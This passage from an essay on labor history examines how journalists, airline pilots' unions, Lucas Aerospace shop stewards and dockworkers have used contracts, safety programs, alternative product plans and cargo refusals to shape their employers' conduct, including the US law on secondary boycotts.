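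Managers elsewhere object to putting such promises in a contract. The New York Times already forbids its newsroom to use generative AI without human guidance and review, but its managers resisted a similar contract term in April because they wanted flexibility as the technology changes. Staff at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, held a one-day strike that month, partly over AI. ProPublica's spokesman, Tyson Evans, said a multiyear contract should not "freeze editorial decisions," according to the Free Speech Center.

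This objection is reasonable against a ban on a particular tool, which could look foolish within a year, but weaker against notice and bargaining, which leave the choice of technology open.

### The French conscience clause

Under Article L7112-5 of the French Labor Code, which derives from a 1935 law, a journalist can resign and collect severance as if she had been dismissed when the owner sells or closes the publication. The article's conscience clause gives her the same right when the publication's character or orientation changes markedly in a way that harms her honor, reputation or moral interests.

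Severance is at least one month's pay per year of service, up to 15 months. For anyone with more than 15 years of service, a special committee sets the amount. After a sale, the journalist does not have to prove that the paper's politics have changed, but under the conscience clause she must prove a marked change. If the employer disputes the change, a court decides.

The law allows an owner to change a paper's editorial line abruptly but makes it expensive. If 50 journalists with ten years' service each left under the clause, the owner would owe them at least 500 months' pay. Owners sometimes accept such losses. In 2023, journalists at the Journal du Dimanche, a Sunday newspaper, went on strike for about 40 days against the appointment of Geoffroy Lejeune, who had edited a hard-right magazine. He became editor anyway, and much of the staff left.

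No general US law gives journalists this right, but a guild could bargain for it. Severance is a form of pay, so the guild could probably strike for a payment triggered by a sale. A payment triggered by a new editorial line would be harder to defend after *Ampersand*, because the publisher could call it a penalty for exercising editorial control.

Owners set the editorial line in both countries. The Washington Post's contract, which the arbitrator Espinosa (2026) quotes in *In the Matter of the Arbitration*, reserves all business decisions to the company "except as limited by a specific provision." The owner therefore decides whatever a contract does not cover. A byline clause lets a reporter who objects to a story keep her name off it and stay in the newsroom. The French clause pays her to leave, which may suit an owner who wants a more compliant staff.

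## Building a permanent safety organization: airline pilots

Nurses and journalists won most of their protections one contract at a time. Airline pilots also have contracts, but their unions keep permanent safety staff who help investigate crashes, review pilots' mistakes with airlines and the government, and lobby for new rules. The largest of these unions, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), represents more than 77,000 pilots at 43 US and Canadian airlines, according to the Reuther Library's *Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA)*.

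A few pilots founded ALPA in secret in 1930, and it began operating openly in 1931. During the Depression, pilots were flying longer hours for less pay in a job that was already dangerous. A limit on hours would improve both their working conditions and their safety. In 1934, after the union's first major lobbying campaign, a federal labor board limited pilots to 85 hours of flying a month, according to *Air Line Pilots Association, International*. ALPA's first president, David Behncke, later lobbied in Washington for safety laws.

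Pilots' technical knowledge also gave the union a place in official crash investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that conducts them, may name as a "party" any organization whose employees or products were involved in a crash and that can supply technical experts. The parties usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. Their experts examine wreckage and recordings alongside the agency's staff, and each party may propose conclusions, but the NTSB alone determines the probable cause. A manufacturer may prefer to blame the pilot, while a union may prefer to blame the aircraft, so each has a reason to check the other's claims.

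To be useful in this role, ALPA needs people who can interpret flight recorder data or analyze a failed part. It therefore uses members' dues to employ engineers and other safety specialists, and it trains volunteer pilots to work with them.

### Bargaining under the Railway Labor Act

Pilots bargain under the Railway Labor Act, which Congress passed for railroads in 1926 and extended to airlines in 1936. Its main purpose is to prevent interruptions to transport, so unions must wait much longer to strike than under the NLRA. Each contract has a date after which either side may seek changes, but the old terms stay in force while a federal agency, the National Mediation Board, tries to bring about an agreement. The union cannot strike until the agency ends mediation and another 30 days pass. The president can then delay a strike further by appointing a board to study the dispute, as President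 Clinton did in 1997, minutes after American Airlines pilots walked out. Disputes over the meaning of an existing contract go to binding arbitration, and the union may not strike over them.

The act has some advantages for pilots. It covers "subordinate officials," so captains can belong to the bargaining unit, whereas the NLRA might exclude them as supervisors because they command a crew. Pilots are also exempt from the NLRA's ban on secondary boycotts. But they can wait years before they may lawfully strike, so they have more reason than most employees to maintain an organization that gets results between contracts.

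### Reporting a mistake

One of those results is the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report their own errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and regulates airlines, approves each airline's program. ASAP began as a test with pilots at one airline, and the FAA published its first guidance on ASAP in January 1997, according to the FAA's *Best Practices for Event Review Committees*.

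Suppose air traffic control clears a flight to climb to 10,000 feet, but the captain sets the autopilot for 11,000 and nobody notices until the plane has passed its assigned altitude. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the current guidance, the case would proceed as follows:

1. The captain files a report with the airline's ASAP manager. If the co-pilot does not file one, the review committee may invite him to. If he still does not, it refers his part in the event to the FAA for investigation.
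2. The manager sends the report, with or without names, to an event review committee. Its members are a manager from the airline, a union representative and an FAA inspector.
3. The committee may interview the crew. It then decides whether to accept the report, which requires a result that all three members can live with. If they cannot agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA inspector decides.
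4. The committee can require corrective action, such as training. If the captain does not complete it satisfactorily, she loses her protection. Her personnel file should not mention it.
5. If the committee finds a wider problem, such as a confusing checklist, it recommends a change to the airline. The airline may decline, but the program's database must record the reason.

The FAA takes no action against a pilot whose report the committee accepts. The airline generally may not use the report to discipline her, even if the committee rejects it. It can still discipline her using evidence it obtained independently.

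The program protects pilots only for honest mistakes. The committee must reject reports of reckless or intentional violations, and of events outside the pilot's work for the airline. It may also reject a report if the pilot has repeated an error that the committee already addressed with them. Reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification get the least protection, because the FAA and the airline may use their full contents against the pilot.

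The union's seat on the committee gives it safety information that other unions usually have to request from the employer. But any party may leave the program at any time and for any reason, so disputes over other matters can end it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2009), an independent safety group, reported that pilot programs at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008 during disagreements between the airlines and their pilots, and that Delta's had stopped in 2006. The union at American accused the airline of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent errors, according to NBC DFW. In *Foundation Regrets American Airlines' Safety Program Demise* (2008), the foundation blamed both sides for letting the program end during contract talks.

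A reporting program can also be too lenient. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009) reviewed ASAP after an FAA inspector complained that a committee had accepted a report about a fatal accident. The auditors called ASAP a potentially valuable tool but found that weak FAA guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse," AIN's *DOT IG* (2009) reported. They wanted the FAA to make clear that the program was not an amnesty.

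### Monitoring flight data

Pilots cannot report errors they did not notice, so many airlines also copy data from aircraft after routine flights and use software to flag events such as a steep descent close to the ground. In the US this is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance. Analysts normally see the data without the crew's names. If they need to know why something happened, a "gatekeeper," often a pilot chosen by the union, identifies the crew and calls them.

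Under its own rules, the FAA does not use data from an approved program to punish pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Pilots' protection from discipline by the airline comes mainly from its agreement with the union. The two programs complement each other because the recorder captures what the aircraft did and the pilots can explain why.

The accident record is consistent with these programs improving safety. After a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, no US passenger airliner crash killed more than one person until January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. But airlines also improved their training and cockpit warning systems in those years, so the record cannot show how many lives the reporting programs saved.

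### Fatigue rules after the Colgan crash

The 2009 crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 killed all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When an alert warned that the plane was close to stalling, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause. It also found that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, though it could not determine how much. The co-pilot had traveled overnight from Seattle to Newark to start work.

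Pilots' unions had sought stricter fatigue rules for years, but the victims' families strengthened the campaign. In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to write such rules, and they took effect in January 2014. Pilots must now have ten hours of rest before duty, including a chance to sleep for eight. The old rules allowed as little as eight hours of rest. A normal duty period can last nine to 14 hours, depending on when it starts and how many flights it includes. The rules also bar pilots from flying when they are too tired and bar airlines from letting them.

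That last provision depends on pilots' willingness to speak up. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines* describes a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions. In the survey, three in four European pilots reported brief involuntary sleep in the cockpit, and many flew tired because they feared sanctions.

The FAA had proposed to cover cargo airlines too, but its final rule exempted them. The FAA calculated that the cost would far exceed the benefit, largely because a cargo crash kills few people. The union at UPS sued and lost. Meanwhile, in August 2013, a UPS cargo plane crashed in Birmingham, Alabama, killing both pilots, and the NTSB listed fatigue among the contributing factors. The NTSB removed both UPS and the union as parties to its investigation because they had commented publicly on it. Bills to end the exemption have repeatedly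 failed in Congress.

### Safety and self-interest

Many of the rules pilots seek would also benefit them financially. Shorter hours, for example, oblige airlines to hire more pilots. The 2010 law also raised the flying experience co-pilots normally need from 250 hours to 1,500. ALPA strongly supports this rule, which makes training longer and more expensive and so limits competition for its members' jobs. The Colgan crash is weak evidence for the 1,500-hour figure, because both pilots had more than 2,000 hours.

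An earlier dispute over crew size is the best test of the union's judgment. In August 1980 the FAA approved a new jet, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. ALPA wanted a third crew member and threatened a walkout. It called off the walkout in March 1981 in return for a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

ALPA argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft and take over some work at busy moments. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had reduced the work, and that a bored third crew member could distract the other two. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) compared the accident records of US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980.

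| Accident rate | Two-member crews | Three-member crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Crew-related accidents, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it. Some other evidence favored ALPA. Two-member crews appeared to report straying from their assigned altitude more often. In 37 percent of the near-collisions that three-member crews reported seeing in time to avoid, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first. But these reports were voluntary and unverified. McLucas and colleagues concluded that crews of two were at least as safe, and that a third member "would not be justified in the interest of safety."

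They thought it was as mistaken to believe that ALPA cared only about jobs as to believe that the airlines cared only about profit. They noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to, so habit may have influenced ALPA's position as much as self-interest did. According to ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard*, the union later accepted two-person crews, after testing had proved them safe.

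Cockpit video is a harder case for the union because its members' privacy conflicts with investigators' need for evidence. In 2000 the NTSB recommended that airliners carry cameras to record the instruments and the crew's actions, which voice and data recorders can leave unclear. ALPA opposed this, arguing that existing recorders were sufficient and that footage of pilots' last moments could leak. The FAA did not adopt the recommendation. Federal law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit video, but it cannot prevent every leak, especially after a crash abroad. The concern is reasonable, and McLucas and colleagues had recommended better protection for voice recordings. Even so, a camera that filmed only the instruments would address much of the union's objection.

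### One pilot or two

The current dispute is over whether one pilot can fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Manufacturers call this extended minimum-crew operations. They argue that automation already does much of the work and new systems could detect when a pilot falls ill and keep the plane safe until the other takes over. Long flights now often carry extra pilots so the crew can rest in turns, and the manufacturers' plan would reduce the number of extra pilots.

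*Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the idea for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Some simulator results were reassuring. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a period of solo flying, although the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. In another test, a pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.

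Other problems were more basic. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. Sensors could not yet detect a sick pilot as reliably as a colleague in the next seat could. The planned solo periods could last two and a half hours, but healthy pilots need a toilet break about every two hours.

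Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated." The manufacturers had not supplied details of the systems they planned to use, so this is a weaker conclusion than finding the idea unsafe. EASA had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*.

In December 2026 a federation of transport unions joined the pilots' campaign against the plan, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. Sara Nelson, who leads a US flight attendants' union, called the plan "cost-cutting dressed up as progress." Rutten and colleagues did not expect it to save money unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' hours.

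Some of the unions' evidence is weak. An ALPA paper on the website Cleared to Dream estimates that 99.9994 percent of the malfunctions pilots respond to end without an accident. The estimate shows that pilots are valuable, but it does not compare one pilot with two. The campaign gained a more relevant example in September 2026, when the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. The decision affected about 1,250 aircraft, according to *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026). The German article *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) cites fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemption's conditions. Still, these small jets lack the automation that manufacturers propose for airliners.

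ALPA's members have jobs at stake now, as they did in 1981, but this time there is less evidence about safety. The 1981 task force could examine more than 19 million departures with two-member crews. No comparable record exists for large airliners with one pilot at the controls, so the manufacturers still have to show that the change is safe.

### Why the system worked for pilots

Pilots had several advantages that most workers lack. Their regulator, the FAA, sits on the review committee and can promise not to punish an honest report, which neither an airline nor a union could do alone. That promise matters because the FAA can take away the license a pilot needs to work. Pilots also die in the crashes they warn about, which makes their warnings more credible. A technician at Harrow Labs who misses a contaminated sample may live in another town and escape the harm. A union that wanted a similar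 reporting scheme at an AI lab would have to find substitutes for most of these advantages.

Public attention also matters, because airline crashes are hard to hide and passengers can imagine themselves on board. Cargo pilots have the same regulator, licenses and personal risk, but their crashes rarely kill anyone else, and they still work under weaker fatigue rules.

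## Proposing other products: the Lucas Aerospace plan

In the 1970s, workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft systems, tried to change what their company produced, whereas pilots' unions try to change only how airlines fly. The workers drew up a plan for about 150 products that would use their skills and meet needs that existing markets neglected, which they called socially useful production. The plan remains the best-known attempt by employees to redesign their employer's business, though the company never carried it out.

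About half of Lucas Aerospace's work was military. *The Lucas Aerospace Workers' Campaign* (Elliott, 1977) reports that the company's workforce fell from 18,000 in 1970 to around 13,000 in 1974, spread over 17 sites and 13 unions. Elliott, a physicist, was an unpaid adviser to the workers, so his account is well informed but partisan.

Each union bargained separately, so managers could easily deal with one group at a time. To prevent this, the unions' shop stewards set up a "combine committee" with one steward from each site. The committee soon proved useful in a 1972 pay dispute, when workers occupied the factory at Burnley, in Lancashire, and won with support from the other sites (Smith, *Socially Useful Production*).

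In November 1974 a delegation from the combine met Tony Benn, the industry minister in the new Labour government, to discuss nationalizing the company. Benn warned that more military projects might be cut and suggested they think about alternative products. The stewards decided to write a full corporate plan themselves.

### How the workers chose the products

The stewards first wrote to about 180 universities, unions and other outside bodies for ideas. Smith reports that only three sent useful replies. The stewards then sent a questionnaire to their own sites, asking what each plant made, what machines and skills it had, and what else it could make. Project teams at each site worked on the answers, and the combine circulated technical reviews of fields such as energy, transport and medicine to prompt more ideas. The stewards also asked community groups and possible customers what they needed.

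The stewards judged each idea by whether it suited the existing workforce and equipment, whether it met a social need, and how it would affect the environment. Roughly half the products had to look profitable. The rest were useful but would probably lose money on the open market, so the stewards hoped public bodies such as the National Health Service would buy them.

Other choices were tactical. The stewards favored products that needed several sites to cooperate, so that the company could not split the workforce by giving one plant a new project. They also feared that managers would take the profitable ideas and drop the others, so in January 1976 they gave the company only an outline with 12 products, although the full plan ran to at least 1,000 pages.

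The plan also proposed teams in which engineers and shop-floor workers shared decisions, and retraining for employees when orders were short. The stewards did not expect Lucas to leave aerospace, and they planned to introduce the new products gradually.

### Three products and their fate

A *heat pump* works like a refrigerator in reverse. A fluid absorbs heat from the outside air as it evaporates, a compressor raises its temperature, and the fluid releases the heat indoors as it condenses. In a gas-powered version, an engine drives the compressor. If the engine turns 30 percent of the gas's energy into mechanical energy, and the pump delivers three units of heat for each unit of mechanical energy, the house gets 0.9 units of heat for each unit of energy in the gas. Capturing heat from the engine could raise that to perhaps 1.3, compared with at most one from a boiler.

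Of the proposed products, the heat pump got furthest inside the company. Managers at Burnley agreed in September 1976 to develop it, and two prototypes were eventually tested in public housing in Milton Keynes. But full production never began. It would have needed other sites, including the electronics plant in Birmingham.

The hybrid power unit combined a small gasoline engine with batteries and an electric motor. In an ordinary car, the engine keeps speeding up and slowing down, which wastes fuel. In the hybrid, the engine would run at a steady, efficient speed to charge the batteries, and the motor would turn the wheels. Lucas did not put the unit into production. Toyota began selling the Prius, the first mass-produced hybrid car, in 1997, although its engine can also drive the wheels directly. The workers' idea was sound, but it did not have a large market until about 20 years after they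 proposed it.

The *road-rail vehicle* was a light bus that could run on roads or railway tracks. Its rubber tires gripped better than steel wheels, so it could climb steeper slopes, and a poor country could lay track without paying to level the ground. The idea came from Richard Fletcher of North East London Polytechnic, one of the three outsiders who had replied. The polytechnic and the workers built and tested a prototype, but Lucas did not manufacture it.

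### Why the company refused

Lucas replied in April 1976 that the best way to protect jobs was to keep making the products it already made well. McLoughlin's *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* (2017) reports that cuts in defense spending had hardly affected the company, which expected about £200 million in military orders over the next decade. Lucas also rejected the suggestion that its products were not useful, saying that civil aircraft served business and leisure and that the country needed military aircraft for its defense.

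The company also objected to the combine committee. It said that recognizing the committee would undermine its agreements with the official unions, and it offered instead to discuss ideas site by site through its usual consultation procedures. The stewards saw this as an attempt to divide them. Many also believed that managers would rather give up profitable ideas than let employees help choose products.

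The company's point about usefulness is fair. People disagree about whether a fighter aircraft does more good than harm, and 13,000 employees have no special authority to settle the question for everyone else. Elliott concedes that the stewards could not produce a truly representative assessment of society's needs. But they could still identify unmet needs, such as those of children with spina bifida, for whom they designed a cart, without first settling whether Britain needed more fighters.

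### The government and the national unions

Benn was moved to another department in 1975. His successors praised the plan but told the stewards to go through official union channels. In May 1978 the minister Gerald Kaufman told Parliament that "the proper negotiating body" was the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions (Hansard, 1978).

The Confederation, an umbrella group for the national unions, did not want an unofficial committee to speak for its members. In April 1978 it told the combine that its constitution did not provide for recognizing such bodies. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's national union federation, had encouraged the stewards in 1976 but apologized after a member union complained. The stewards therefore spent years being referred from the company to ministers, then to the unions, and back to the company.

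By the summer of 1978 the Confederation had set up a working group that included some of the combine's stewards. The group's report proposed eight products for the sites under threat. The Labour MP Audrey Wise told Parliament in 1979 that managers at some sites had ordered staff to withhold all information from the group, according to Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace*. The government finally brought the company and the unions together in February 1979, but the meeting achieved little. Three months later, the general election was won by Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives, who had little interest in the plan.

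### Jobs saved and lost

The workers' clearest success came before they had finished the plan. In 1975 Lucas wanted its Hemel Hempstead plant to stop making ball screws for industrial customers, which would have eliminated 480 jobs. Ball screws turn rotation into precise straight-line movement, for example in machine tools. The stewards argued in a 40-page market study that demand was growing and that managers had neglected orders. The workers also banned overtime and threatened to occupy the plant and keep it running. Management reversed its decision, and no jobs were lost.

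In February 1977 Lucas announced about 1,100 layoffs. The workers again banned overtime and refused to move some parts between sites, and by November nobody had been laid off. Elliott counts this as a success for the campaign, although the threat of strikes may have mattered more than the list of products.

The reprieve ended in March 1978, when the company announced plans to close sites in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. The government offered £8 million toward a new factory near Liverpool, which was expected to employ about 500 people, and the Confederation claimed some of the credit. By early 1979, the Labour MP Tom Litterick put the workforce at about 11,000, a figure he said the company disputed. The campaign probably delayed some layoffs but did not stop the company from shrinking.

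Mike Cooley, a design engineer and one of the combine's leaders, also lost his job. Lucas dismissed him in 1981, complaining about the time he spent on union business. That year he won the Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, for his work on socially useful production and on technology that supports workers' skills instead of replacing them. The prize money went to the combine.

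### Why the plan failed

One explanation is that the workers had no legal right to bargain over products. British law did not require Lucas to discuss what it made, and US law also mostly leaves that choice to the employer. This helps explain how managers avoided discussing the plan with the combine for three years, until they did so in a television studio. But a duty to bargain would not have obliged the company to agree. The ball-screw workers also lacked this right, but they won because they could disrupt production and show that customers wanted the product.

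The combine's unofficial status gave ministers and managers a reason to avoid it. In their 1982 history of the campaign, Hilary Wainwright and Dave Elliott, who also wrote the 1977 account, argue that the Confederation's insistence on controlling contact with ministers was a major difficulty. They say that three years of procedure left the combine too weak to resist the company after the 1979 election. Official status would probably not have been enough, though, because the company gave little ground even to the Confederation's own working group and preferred aerospace regardless of who proposed the alternatives.

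Weak markets were a more serious problem. The economist Grahame Thompson, who reviewed Wainwright and Elliott's book in Marxism Today, thought the stewards should have concentrated on fewer products. He added that a working prototype does not prove that a product can pay for itself. Les Huckfield, another industry minister, warned that moving from military to civilian work would take about five years and that entering new markets could require heavy investment. He also did not want other workers to lose their jobs because of new ones at Lucas. The stewards had left marketing to the company, which was risky because the company did not want the products.

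However, nobody properly tested the market. MPs asked the government to pay for a feasibility study, which would have cost little compared with the new factory, but no study had begun by the 1979 debate.

The last explanation, *a lack of political support*, overlaps with the market problem. The government would have been the main customer for kidney machines, public transport and heating for public housing, so the size of the market was partly a political decision. The government was also giving Lucas grants and buying its military equipment, and it could have made some of that money conditional on a trial of a few products. McLoughlin finds that ministers instead wanted to protect an industry that provided jobs, exports and weapons. Huckfield valued Britain's defense exports at about £850 million a year.

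The lack of a committed customer therefore best explains the plan's failure, though the other problems made it harder to find one. Even with government orders, some of the 150 products would surely have failed. A union proposing new products today would do better to choose two or three and find a buyer before approaching the employer.

### From London's workshops to Florence

The plan inspired similar proposals at other companies, including the arms manufacturer Vickers, where managers also resisted. It had more practical influence in London. After Lucas dismissed him, Cooley became technology director of the Greater London Enterprise Board, an agency of the city's left-wing council. The board set up Technology Networks, community workshops where residents could use machine tools and develop products with help from engineers. The workshops depended on public money, and Thatcher's government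 abolished the council in 1986. Smith writes that the surviving initiatives turned toward training and small businesses and gave up much of their original political purpose.

A recent attempt in Italy began after the owners of a GKN car-parts factory at Campi Bisenzio, near Florence, announced in July 2021 that it would close, with the loss of more than 400 jobs. Workers occupied the site and, with outside experts, planned a cooperative that would make solar panels and cargo bicycles. In July 2025, *En Italie, les ouvriers de GKN luttent pour la reconversion écologique*, an article in the French magazine Socialter, reported that the plan had never been closer to succeeding.

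A year later, in August 2026, the workers decided to end the occupation in return for unpaid wages and said they had a new plan, according to Braun (2026), in *Besetzte GKN-Fabrik bei Florenz*. In September the local authorities adopted a planning scheme for the site, which newspapers said would reserve it for industry. The scheme still needed final approval from the Tuscany region, according to Met's *Ex GKN, adottato il Piano Regolatore Consortile*, an official notice. Zazoom's *Gkn finita l’occupazione Una catena al cancello Blindato il concordato* (2026) reported that by mid-October the workers had left and the owner had regained full control.

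Unlike the combine, the Florence workers did not need a reluctant employer to adopt their products. But they had to find a factory and the money to run it, and after five years they had neither.

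## Refusing the work: dockworkers, factory workers and scientists

The Lucas stewards needed their employer's cooperation to make something new. Other workers have simply refused to work on a particular cargo, engine or research contract. They can start without a plan, a buyer or management's consent, but the refusal can fail within days if someone else does the work.

| What workers refused or held up | How long | Who paid | What changed |
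|---|---|---|---|
| Pig iron for Japan, Port Kembla, Australia, 1938–39 | Nearly ten weeks | The dockworkers, who went without wages, and 4,000 steel company employees who lost their jobs | The dockworkers loaded the iron but won an unofficial promise of no more shipments |
| Jet engines for Chile, East Kilbride, Scotland, 1974–78 | Four years | Mainly Chile's air force | Part of the air force lacked working engines |
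| South African cargo, San Francisco, 1984 | Eleven days | Importers waiting for their goods | A court order ended the boycott, which had made national news |
| Steel bound for Israel, Gioia Tauro, Italy, 2026 | About seven months by late October | The cargo's owners | Customs held 17 containers while officials decided whether they could travel on |

### Pig iron and jet engines

On November 15, 1938, dockworkers at Port Kembla, south of Sydney, walked off the job after confirming that a load of pig iron was going to Japan. Japan had invaded China the year before. The buyer, Japan Steel Works, made military equipment, and the dockworkers feared that the iron would be made into bombs and used in China, and perhaps one day against Australia.

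The employers could not easily replace the union dockworkers. Indian sailors on the ship, the Dalfram, refused to move it to another berth where nonunion workers might have loaded it. In December the attorney general, Robert Menzies, applied a law that required dockworkers to hold a government license. Only one person took out a license, and protesters publicly burned it.

Later that month the steel company BHP laid off 4,000 people and blamed the dispute. Money from other unions and truckloads of food from Sydney's Chinese community helped the dockworkers' families hold out until January 21. The dockworkers then agreed to load the iron "under protest," on the understanding that no more would follow. Historians disagree about whether the shipments stopped, which matters because the Dalfram's cargo was only part of a 300,000-ton contract.

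The Scottish workers lost much less by refusing. In September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, and air force jets bombed his palace. Within days, workers at a Rolls-Royce plant in East Kilbride, near Glasgow, passed a motion condemning the coup. Workers at many other British workplaces did the same, but this plant serviced engines for the Hawker Hunter, the main jet in Chile's air force. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) reports that it was by then the only plant in the world that did so. When Chilean engines arrived for maintenance in 1974, the workers refused to service them. The Herald reports that the refusal lasted four years, until the engines disappeared from the factory overnight. The workers could sustain it because they kept servicing other engines and were still paid.

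The boycott's effect on Chile is less certain. The filmmaker Bustos Sierra gives his estimate in the title of *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years*, while Jacobin, a socialist magazine, writes that it grounded most of the air force. Both sympathize with the workers, so their figures are best treated as upper estimates. Chile's later democratic government took the boycott seriously enough to give three of the workers its highest honor for foreign civilians.

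### One ship in San Francisco

At a monthly meeting in 1984, members of Local 10 of the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU) watched a documentary about apartheid and then voted unanimously to boycott South African cargo. The first motion was to refuse the next ship that carried South African goods, but an amendment narrowed this to the goods alone, according to FoundSF's *Bay Area Longshore Workers Fought Against Apartheid*.

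When the Nedlloyd Kimberley docked at Pier 80 on November 24, the dockworkers unloaded everything except the auto parts, steel and wine from South Africa. That cargo stayed in the hold for eleven days while hundreds of supporters protested daily (Cole 2013, *No Justice, No Ships Get Loaded*). Refusing only this cargo, rather than the whole ship, gave the dockworkers some paid work and made their target obvious. However, the boycott had no legal protection because they were refusing only part of the job.

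The employers' association proposed unloading the ship in Stockton, an inland port, but the ILWU local there refused as well. This account comes from Militant Longshoreman (2011), a participant's newsletter later posted online. A federal injunction then declared the boycott illegal, and the union's officers told members to unload the cargo. Militant Longshoreman argues that the officers gave in too soon and that public support could have defeated the injunction.

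The eleven-day boycott at Pier 80 delayed one cargo but did not close the port to South African trade. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1986) reports that dockworkers unloaded South African goods at the same pier in March 1986, after police arrested 57 demonstrators. The boycott may have affected public opinion more than trade. *Keeping the ILWU Legacy Alive!*, LaborNet's announcement of a commemorative event, reports that Nelson Mandela praised the boycott after his release from prison. Congress imposed sanctions on South Africa in 1986 after a far broader campaign for them, and nobody can say how much the boycott contributed.

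### Arms cargo in European ports

In May 2019 dockworkers in Genoa refused to load generators onto a Saudi ship, the Bahri Yanbu, because they believed the Saudi military would use them in its war in Yemen. In June 2025 dockworkers at Fos, near Marseille, refused to load machine-gun parts for Israel. Both ships left without the cargo. Waiting in port is expensive, so a carrier may prefer to leave a few containers behind. The exporter can still send them by another route.

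Both refusals depended on knowing what was in the boxes. That is much harder at Gioia Tauro in southern Italy, a port that transfers containers from large ships to smaller ones and handled the equivalent of more than 12,000 standard containers a day in 2025. "A simple worker can't know the contents," union leader Peppe Marra said in *Instruments of Death* (2026), an article from the left-wing campaigning organization Progressive International.

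In March 2026, campaigners told the port's unions about containers of Indian steel that they believed would go to an Israeli ammunition maker. Dockworkers checked what they could, and the unions then filed complaints, picketed outside the port and brought in members of parliament. Customs classified the steel as "dual-use," meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and held it while Italy's arms-export authority considered the case. The workers supplied information and pressure, but a government decision kept the containers in the port, and officials could reverse it.

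On October 30, 2026, coordinated union strikes against arms shipments covered 113 ports in 22 countries, according to MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments* (2026). About 3,000 dockworkers and seafarers walked out at the Greek port of Piraeus. The strikers also wanted higher pay and better protection for crews in war zones, so the turnout does not show how many would have struck over arms alone.

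Campaigners said the strike would halt 52,000 containers, a figure Reuters could not verify. The Chief's *Dockworkers worldwide strike against arms shipments* (2026) reported that in Italy, where unions had called a general strike for the same day, the government ordered transport workers back to work and disruption was milder than expected. Ed Anderson, who studies supply chains at the University of Texas, told the Associated Press that "just one day is not that much in terms of disruption," according to ABC News' *Dockworkers stage international strikes to denounce arms shipments* (2026). Shippers can plan around a strike announced in advance. Refusing to handle one cargo disrupts less trade but may do more to keep that cargo from its buyer.

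### Secondary boycotts under US law

In the United States, a cargo refusal usually counts as a secondary boycott, in which a union pressures one business to stop dealing with another. Section 8(b)(4)(B) of the NLRA forbids such boycotts. The two leading cases came from a boycott by the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a strongly anticommunist union on the East and Gulf coasts. On January 9, 1980, its president, Thomas Gleason, ordered members to refuse all Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan.

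One of the businesses affected was Allied International, an American company that imported Russian wood. An American shipping line carried the wood to Boston, where another American company employed ILA members to unload it. The boycott stopped Allied's shipments and forced it to cut its purchases. Allied sued the union under a federal law that allows victims of a secondary boycott to seek damages.

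The ILA replied that its dispute was a political one with the Soviet Union. In *ILA v. Allied International* (1982), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this defense. The ILA had no quarrel with the three American companies and wanted nothing from them, so they were the kind of neutral parties Congress had meant to protect. The statute made no exception for political aims, and the Court thought it would often be hard to separate them from labor aims. The union now faced heavy damages, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US dockers liable in Soviet boycott*.

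Two months later the Court ruled on the same boycott again and gave the union a partial victory. In Jacksonville, Florida, ILA members had refused to load a chemical used in fertilizer onto three ships bound for the Soviet Union. Their contract banned strikes "of any kind or degree whatsoever." The employer wanted a judge to order them back to work while an arbitrator decided whether they had broken the contract.

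In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals, Inc. v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the US Supreme Court refused to allow an injunction against a work stoppage over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Norris-La Guardia Act of 1932 bars federal courts from issuing injunctions against work stoppages in most labor disputes. Congress passed it because judges had been breaking strikes whose aims they disliked. The Court held that a disagreement over whether a contract permits a stoppage is a labor dispute, whatever the workers' motive. It does allow an injunction when a union strikes over a grievance that it promised to take to arbitration, but no arbitrator could resolve the union's objection to the invasion.

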